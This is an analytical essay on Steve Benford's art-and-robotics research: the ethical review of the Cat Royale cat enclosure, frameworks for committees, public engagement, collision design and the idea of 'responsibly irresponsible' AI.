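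In *Toward an integrated ethical review process*, Nannoni and Mancini (2024) score research procedures from 1 to 5 on each of the four principles. For consent, 5 means that animals can choose whether and how to engage, and 1 means that they cannot dissent or withdraw. Nobody has published a score for Cat Royale, but the games would probably score 4 or 5, since a cat could refuse any of them. Confinement in the enclosure would score closer to 2. Nannoni and Mancini's example of a 2 is taking a blood sample unless the animal shows distress. Cat Royale similarly kept the cats in the enclosure unless a person saw a welfare reason to take them out.

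The decision may still be right despite its low score. Nannoni and Mancini accept that an animal's refusal can harm it, as when it rejects medicine it needs, but they also count the distress of being overruled as a harm. In this case, though, the danger came from the layout of the studio. A safe passage to the cats' living quarters might have removed the danger from the cables and the open door, leaving only the artistic reason for keeping the cats in. That reason is much weaker under a principle that puts the individual animal's interests first.

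### Beneficiary-epistemology space

Benford and colleagues later concluded that most of the arguments with the committees involved two questions. They made each question an axis of a chart they call beneficiary-epistemology space.

The first axis shows who benefits from the research, with humans at one end and animals at the other. It also prompts researchers to ask who bears the risks, since the hardest cases are those in which one group may be harmed for another's benefit and cannot refuse. For Cat Royale, those affected included the audience, the artists, the owner, the three cats, the cats' siblings, who were temporarily separated from them, and the artists' dog, which had to stay out of the studio.

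The second axis concerns epistemology, or what people accept as valid knowledge, and runs from positivism to interpretivism. Positivists think knowledge should be objective and tested by observation and experiment. Interpretivists accept people's own understandings as legitimate knowledge and think researchers can never be completely separate from what they study.

| | Who usually benefits | What counts as knowledge | Dispute this helps to explain |
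|---|---|---|---|
| Cat Royale | Humans and animals | Interpretation, design and artistic judgement | Was it for the cats or for the audience? |
| Animal welfare body | Mostly humans, through medical research | Experiments | The missing experimental design |
| Computer science committee | Humans | A broad range, including design and art | Approval for the human side only |
| Veterinary committee | Mostly animals | Experiments | The "one-off" statement |

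The chart is most useful for the veterinary committee. Its members and the team both cared about benefiting cats, but they disagreed about how anybody could know that the cats had benefited. That disagreement is easy to miss when both sides are talking about welfare.

The chart is less helpful for understanding the conflict over the closed door. Artist-led research and ACI design sit close together on the knowledge axis because both are interpretive. Yet the artists needed the cats to stay in view, while the ACI researchers wanted them to be able to withdraw. The two axes do not separate these positions, so Benford and colleagues have to explain the conflict in words, which they do at length. The chart also has no place for reputational risk, which two of the committees raised explicitly. Benford and colleagues say that they simplified where the disciplines sit on the chart, and note that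 medical and veterinary researchers sometimes use methods from the social sciences and humanities.

### Harms, benefits and borrowed methods

The team found it easier to identify possible harms than to establish benefits. Practical measures could usually reduce the harms they identified, such as injury to a cat or online abuse of a researcher. Benefits were harder to establish because the committees first had to accept that the project would produce worthwhile knowledge.

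Committees that review medical experiments on animals face a version of this problem, since the harm to the animals is immediate and certain, while the benefit to patients may be years away or never arrive. In Cat Royale, harm was only possible, and the team had taken many steps to prevent it. But preventing harm is not itself a benefit, and Benford and colleagues concede that it was unclear what objective grounds they had for claiming to have benefited these cats, or cats in general.

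They were also using veterinary tools, including the play scale behind the happiness score, for purposes that veterinary scientists might regard as bogus science. If a cat had been hurt, the public reaction could have made it harder for the university's veterinary researchers to do their work. Benford and colleagues warn that HCI researchers, themselves included, borrow from other fields so often that they risk becoming "research tourists", who take methods home and leave others to deal with the damage. The team recruited a recognised veterinary researcher and talked the differences through with the committee.

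Benford and colleagues are more sympathetic to concerns about reputational risk than some social scientists, who have accused ethics committees of using an institution's reputation as an excuse to block awkward research. The team says its own committees were not trying to close the project down, and that the discussions alerted the researchers to risks to junior colleagues and other departments. They showed drafts of the paper to committee members, a courtesy that may also have softened it.

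None of the committees offered expertise in aesthetics. The artists had chosen cats partly because they are cute yet aloof, which might make viewers uneasy about handing them over to a robot. The application gave only practical reasons, such as the cats' size. The team thought the artistic reason was outside the committees' scope, or perhaps feared that it would confuse matters further. They now suspect that unspoken discomfort influenced the committees' reactions. In 2015, Benford and colleagues had suggested that ethics committees might need members with experience of delivering artistic performances. Even without such members, the team could have stated the artistic reason, because a committee needs to know what is meant to be provocative about a work to judge it properly.

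### Fewer committees or better conversations?

Benford and colleagues present their account as a response to two earlier papers on HCI and ethical review. Barry Brown and colleagues argued in *Five Provocations for Ethical HCI Research* (2016) that institutional committees "delay and damage research out of proportion to any harm they prevent". They complained that reviewers from other disciplines can impose nonsensical requirements, and wanted researchers and their institutions to take responsibility instead of relying on "legalistic bureaucracy". Cosmin Munteanu and colleagues were more hopeful in *Situational Ethics* (2015). They had sought approval for four projects with vulnerable people, including soldiers and the parents of sick infants, and found that talking to the committees led to satisfactory solutions. They urged researchers to treat committees as partners.

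Cat Royale mostly supports Munteanu's position. The committees made the team clarify what the project was for, improve the welfare protocol and prepare for hostile publicity. A team relying only on its own sense of responsibility might have done some of this, but it would have had less reason to tell the public that its findings did not apply to other cats. It is hard to judge how much the review delayed the project, because it ran in parallel with the design.

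Brown's complaint still has some merit. This was the flagship artwork of a national programme, led by a senior professor, and colleagues gave informal advice beyond their formal duties. A doctoral student with a similar idea might have given up after the first refusal. Deborah Martin and Joshua Inwood, whose work Benford and colleagues cite, warn that face-to-face discussions with committees can involve large power differences, especially for students and researchers without secure jobs.

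Benford and colleagues make three proposals. The first is that researchers place their project, its methods and their local committees on the chart at the outset, so that they can see where arguments are likely. This takes almost no effort, and might have helped the Cat Royale team anticipate trouble over experimental design.

Their second proposal is for each project to set up an ethical advisory panel while it is still choosing its questions and methods. The panel might include artists, animal researchers, owners, welfare organisations and advocates who speak for the animals' interests. Members of the ethics committees could also join if they took no part in the later formal review. A project might pick advisers who already like the idea, so a panel should not replace independent review.

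In the longer term, Benford and his colleagues would like universities to create joint HCI-ACI committees whose members understand both fields. Such a committee would probably not have asked the Cat Royale team for an experimental design. It might also have been less likely to insist on the "one-off" statement, which came from people who did not share the team's assumptions. The proposal depends on growing demand, and few universities are likely to have enough of these projects to justify a permanent committee. An animal welfare body with legal duties would presumably still have to see the application, so the new committee could add an extra stage.

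The 2024 paper applies the chart to one project, and the paper's authors were themselves the applicants. One retrospective case can show that the chart organises a complicated story, but not that it can predict how an application will go. A better test would be for several teams to fill in the chart before applying and then compare their expectations with the committees' responses. Benford and colleagues suggest that others could extend it to plants and the wider environment, and speculate about whether artificial intelligences might one day deserve a place on it.

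Benford's later work has continued to develop the idea that ethics should go on throughout a project. *Friction in Processual Ethics* (Garrett, Brundell et al., 2025), which he co-wrote, describes professional dancers with different disabilities improvising with an industrial robot arm. Coventry University had approved the research, but the dancers, roboticists and designers still disagreed about how to dance safely with the robot. Garrett and colleagues treat such friction as a way to expose assumptions that an approval form would miss, including the researchers' own about disability. The dancers could challenge those assumptions directly and change how the team worked, which the cats could do only through their behaviour.

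## The public as advisers, audiences and participants

Members of the public have played very different roles in Benford's projects. Fifteen people advised Blast Theory while it was making Cat Royale, and far more watched the result. In other works, people have ridden a mechanical bull designed to throw them off, danced with a robot arm or hugged a robot. In a statement written for Blast Theory's project page before the show opened, Benford described two ways to involve people in responsible innovation. Researchers can design a technology with the people it affects, starting as early as possible, or they can work with artists who know how to draw an audience into a difficult question. He said Cat Royale excited him because it combined the two.

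### Fifteen advisers

Blast Theory recruited the Audience Advisory Panel through an open call to people anywhere in the UK who loved cats, technology or both. It wanted the panel to reflect contemporary society, and encouraged applications from people of colour, disabled and neurodivergent people, LGBTQ+ people and people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. The panel met five times. Benford and colleagues describe its members only by their interests in the arts, technology and cats, so it is unclear how closely they matched the range of people Blast Theory wanted.

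The call was also unlikely to attract many people who disliked the whole idea. The RRI cards include the question of who opposes a project, and a panel of people who love cats or technology is not the best group to answer it.

The panel's job was to review progress and give advice. Its members and the animal specialists took part in early discussions that identified four ethical problems: whether to use cats, whether to put them in a public gallery, whether a machine could measure happiness, and how much freedom the cats should have. These discussions affected the work, including the decision to keep the cats out of the galleries. But Benford and colleagues don't separate the panel's suggestions from anyone else's.

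The ethics committees determined whether the project could go ahead, the artists controlled the artwork, and only the welfare officer, the owner and the artists could decide to take a cat out of the enclosure. It is less clear what the panel could decide, and the artists, who had chosen it, were free to ignore it. Still, its members met while the work could change, when RAi UK wants engagement to happen. Benford and colleagues cite the panel as a precedent for the ethical advisory panels they recommend to other projects. Those projects could make the arrangement more accountable by publishing what their panels recommended and how the team responded.

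The volunteers who labelled video clips of cats had no say in the design. They sorted the behaviour into 40 kinds, such as batting at an object, but in the end the artists scored the cats' play by hand.

### The cat utopia

The artists called the enclosure a "utopia" for two reasons. They wanted to give the cats the best possible life for twelve days, and they wanted viewers to ask what a utopia for a cat would be, how a computer could measure happiness, and whether they would trust a similar machine with a person they loved. In *How Artists Improvise and Provoke Robotics*, Benford, Garrett and colleagues (2024) also ask whether people would benefit from living in a world where robots met all their needs.

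Benford has long been interested in this kind of ambiguity, and in 2003 he co-wrote a paper with William Gaver and Jacob Beaver on how designers could use it. When the Cat Royale team had to explain the "utopia" to the computer science ethics committee, they pointed to a history of such work in art and HCI. That history includes deliberate over-precision, or giving a more exact figure than anyone could justify. The happiness score in the footage's captions seems a good example, because a viewer who reads that Ghostbuster became 3% happier after a game with a toy propeller may well wonder how anyone could know.

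*Five Provocations for a More Creative TAS* (Benford, Hazzard and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier work that used a similar device on people. The design company Next Game led this work, *Sensitive Pictures*, at the Munch Museum in Oslo. Visitors looked at paintings, reported how they felt, and then had a scripted phone call with a fictional Edvard Munch while software tried to read emotions from their faces. At the end they received postcards summarising their emotional data, and they could judge the software's reading against what they had felt. Viewers of *Cat Royale* could not check a reading with the cat Ghostbuster, which makes the question of trust more pressing but also makes it easier to accept an inaccurate number.

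The computer science committee raised a different concern, that media coverage of AI often falls into "extremes of either utopia or dystopia", which can polarise discussion and leave little room for nuance. This was a fair point, since the artwork itself used the word "utopia". The artists defended the word by saying they used it so that people would question it. That is more likely to work on someone who watches the film long enough to see the arm get tangled in its toys than on someone who reads a headline. The University of Nottingham announced the London showing with a pun about cats and AI being a perfect partnership, and put Benford's remarks about the "deeper questions" further down.

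Ambiguity can also mislead people about the technology. Blast Theory's page introduces the robot as "controlled by an AI", and mentions only later that a person has to approve each game. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that most of the intelligence was human. A viewer who misses this may conclude that an AI can safely look after cats, when the cats were safe largely because people were looking after them. The artists can reasonably leave viewers unsure whether they would want such a machine, but they have much less reason to leave them unsure who was running it, since people need to know that to form a useful opinion about trust.

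### Counting visitors

Blast Theory reports an audience of more than 400,000 for Cat Royale's time-delayed video stream in Brisbane. Schneiders and colleagues also report tens of thousands of YouTube views, thousands of likes on social media and long comment threads. Blast Theory's *Cat Royale takes home a Webby People's Voice Award* reports that the project also won this public vote.

These figures are weak evidence of the engagement that RRI requires. The Brisbane installation was in the Queen Street Mall, a busy shopping street, and Blast Theory does not say how many of the 400,000 stopped or for how long. People can like a clip simply because the cat is charming. Benford and colleagues also report that the artists fielded many questions and that there was no sign of a backlash. This offers some reassurance to the committee that worried about protests, but some people may have been calm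 because they hadn't thought about the issues.

Cao and colleagues note that audience figures, awards and critical acclaim give researchers evidence for "powerful impact stories". British universities need these stories when they account for their public funding. A large audience is also much easier to document than a changed opinion.

Kate Devlin of King's College London, who studies how people react to technology, designed a survey about the use of AI for care in the home, and Science Gallery London invited visitors to fill it in when it showed the film in 2023. Visitors in Brisbane also had a questionnaire. In July 2026 Schneiders, Benford, Devlin and two colleagues presented *Provoking Public Reflection on Robotics and AI through Cat Royale, an Artistic Installation* at the Creativity and Cognition conference in London. Somabotics' *Publications* lists the paper but doesn't give its method,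 sample or findings.

Even a good survey of visitors would have limits. People who go to an exhibition about AI and stop to answer questions are probably more interested in the subject than most. Their answers could show what they thought after seeing the film, and perhaps which scenes influenced their views. To show that the film had changed their minds, researchers would also need to survey them beforehand, or compare them with similar people who had not seen it.

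### Robots that collide with people

Riding the Broncomatic, a mechanical rodeo bull, was riskier for the public than watching a film about cats. Benford's lab and the artist Brendan Walker worked on the ride between 2010 and 2012. Riders wore a chest strap that measured their breathing. The more they breathed, the more points they scored, but the more the bull turned. Some riders held their breath to stay on, knowing that they would soon have to gasp and that the ride would then get worse, and some of them enjoyed this part most.

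The team used Lego motors to push the bull's ordinary controls instead of rewiring it, so their software could not override the manufacturer's safety limits. A person stood by with a stop button, and riders who fell off landed on an inflatable cushion.

In *Tangles*, Benford, Garrett and their co-authors extend this interest to collisions in general. Engineers usually try to prevent unwanted contact between a person and a robot, or to keep the force below the level that causes discomfort. Benford and his colleagues accept this approach for factories and roads. But they think collisions will be inevitable as robots move into homes, where children and pets run about, so the question becomes how people will collide with robots.

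They also point out that avoiding contact has drawbacks. A very cautious robot can get stuck in a crowd, and near misses can be dangerous too. In one study of road incidents involving horses, 44.5% of injuries came from incidents in which nothing hit the horse. They go further and argue that some collisions are good for people, citing research suggesting that risky play helps children develop physically and learn to manage their emotions, and noting that many adults enjoy contact sports.

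To develop these ideas, the researchers explored collisions with telepresence robots, mobility aids and a four-legged robot in a two-day workshop. They used soma design, a method in which designers use their own bodily experience as material. From this they derived nine stages of a collision: consent, preparation, launch, contact, ripple, sting, untangle, debris and reflect. They then applied the stages to an accident in which a drone hit a person, and to the cats' games in Cat Royale.

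Three of the nine stages come before contact and five after. This is the most practical part of the framework, because a designer who considers only the force of impact will miss much of what can go wrong. For example, after Clover won her tug-of-war with the arm, the toy's string pulled over the water fountain.

The authors borrow a phrase from research on children's play and say that designers should keep people "as safe as necessary" instead of "as safe as possible". Somebody then has to decide how much safety is necessary. Rugby players know the rules, have a fair idea of how hard a tackle will be, and can leave the team, whereas a household robot's manufacturer would choose how much force it uses, and a visiting grandparent might know nothing about it. The research on play concerns playgrounds and other children, so colliding with a machine may not have the same benefits. The authors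 also suggest that constant collision avoidance could limit people's understanding of the world, but they say this is speculation.

Consent is harder still, because people who agree in advance may not know what they have agreed to until they feel it, and may then be unable to withdraw safely. According to the paper, pulling out of a tackle can be more dangerous than following through, and the same could be true of stopping a robot suddenly while it is supporting someone's weight. Designers would therefore have to tell people beforehand at what point they can no longer withdraw. The person hit by the drone had not agreed to anything, and although the nine stages can help investigators understand such an accident, they don't make up for the lack of consent.

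### Dancing with robots and hugging them

The dancers in Different Bodies had much more control over what happened to them. The project brings together the Candoco Dance Company, Coventry University's Centre for Dance Research, Nottingham and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Benford and colleagues describe its first five workshops, in which professional dancers with different disabilities tried moving with machines, including a telepresence robot, a robot dog and an industrial arm made by Franka.

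The dancers' improvisations led the team to choose the Franka arm. The dancers liked how it moved and the possibilities for physical contact, and it reminded them of their own bodies and prostheses. The roboticists connected two of these arms so that one could copy the other in real time. One dancer could push an arm with their hands and body while another improvised around the arm that copied it.

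The group worked out its safety practice together, learning where and how to touch the robot arms, rearranging the room, and assigning each robot an observer with an emergency stop button. The disabled dancers were highly skilled at managing risk, although some had expected them to be especially vulnerable. The robots had seemed powerful and dangerous, but they froze when the dancers pushed them towards their physical limits, and the group began to see the robots as vulnerable too.

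The dancers also resisted using the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person simulates what a machine cannot yet do, and preferred to work creatively with the arm's real limitations. They were engaged more directly than Cat Royale's advisory panel, because they took the physical risk themselves and helped to choose the robot and set the rules for touching it. Unlike a gallery visitor who meets a robot for a few minutes, they were also professionals who know their bodies unusually well and had several workshops in which to learn.

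Embrace Angels brings close contact of this kind to the public. The project showed it at Nottingham Contemporary, an art gallery, on 22 and 23 July 2025. In its announcement, listed in Somabotics' *Press, PR & Media*, the university asked how people would feel about "giving a robot a cuddle". The team later took it to the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, according to Somabotics' *News*. Neither notice reports how many people took part, what they felt or whether anyone backed out, so the notices are evidence that the team can stage such an encounter in public, but not of what people gain from it.

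*Ethical Capability*, a June 2026 paper by Garrett, Benford and seven co-authors, may discuss such encounters further. Its subtitle refers to "relational processes of human-machine reconfiguration", but Somabotics lists the paper without an abstract or details of its participants or results.

### Provocation and precaution

Benford's Somabotics fellowship is based on the idea that "the purpose of AI is to help humans make meaning" of the world, themselves and their relationship to AI. On this view, meaning comes from experiences that people have to interpret, which artists are especially good at creating. People also understand the world through their bodies, so an AI that supports meaning should engage the body as well as the mind.

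This is a good account of what an artist might do with a robot, but too narrow an account of what AI is for. Someone who uses AI to look for a tumour wants a correct answer, and can find meaning elsewhere. The step from meaning to bodies is also weaker than it looks, since people have always found a great deal of meaning in novels. The more modest case in Somabotics' *About us* would be enough to justify the work: researchers have studied robots' bodies and minds far more than the human experience of touching them.

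The fellowship's most provocative idea is that AI might become "responsibly irresponsible". The phrase comes from the *Five Provocations* paper and also appears in Instruments Lab's *Creatively Embodying Musical AI*, the abstract of a talk by Benford and Juan Martinez Avila. In the paper, Benford and colleagues challenge the assumption that autonomous systems should always be dependable, explainable, controllable and cautious tools. They would like some systems to play, provoke improvisation, invite interpretation, tempt people to surrender control, and act as creative partners.

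Benford and his co-authors use "responsible irresponsibility" to mean letting people appear to behave irresponsibly with a technology while someone makes sure they are safe. People can test the machine and themselves inside the artwork's boundary, which the co-authors call its frame, while artists, venues and funders outside it remain accountable for safety and consent. The Broncomatic fits this description well because its riders gave up control to a mechanical bull but still had the protection of the cushion, the operator and the manufacturer's limits.

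In *Climb!*, a duet by Maria Kallionpää for a pianist and a robotic piano, people risked embarrassment. The pianist's success or failure at difficult passages determined the route through the music, so performers needed to make some mistakes to vary the piece. The system once failed completely and the pianist had to apologise to the audience, which was unpleasant but harmed no one.

So provocation and precaution are compatible, at least when people know they have entered an artwork, the possible harm is small or recoverable, and somebody outside the game can stop it. In Cat Royale, precaution helped the provocation. Benford and colleagues wanted viewers to think about trust without being distracted by worry for the individual cats, which required the cats to be well looked after. But the cats could not know they were in an artwork, so the people around them had to be more careful than with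 adult volunteers.

The idea is riskier outside a gallery. Benford and colleagues suggest, for example, that a system could be openly opinionated, revealing and perhaps amplifying its biases so that people can challenge them. In an exhibition, this could teach visitors a lot about how AI reflects the people who trained it, but in software that decides who gets a mortgage, amplifying a bias would harm the applicants even if people learned from it.

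The authors recognise much of this. They say that it would be dangerous for a safety-critical system to fail deliberately, that surrendering control presumes it is safe to do so, and that accident investigators may need a factual explanation instead of an invitation to interpret. They accept caution but object to making it the only principle of design. Benford has also taken these questions to more technical audiences. Somabotics' *at the Royal Society & Royal Academy of Engineering*, a colleague's account from 2025, describes a keynote in which he used Cat Royale to raise questions about improvisation, ethics and control. *Doing AI Differently*, a white paper he co-wrote with a large group the same year, draws on the humanities to rethink the foundations of AI.

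Homes are the hardest case. Benford and colleagues want people to be able to play with the machines that enter their living rooms and lawns, though not with autonomous vehicles on motorways. A home has no operator with a stop button and no inflatable cushion, and a child or a guest may not have agreed to play. The protection would have to be built into the machine. Cat Royale's small, weak arm provided some of that protection, but a robot mower that can injure a hedgehog does not provide enough.
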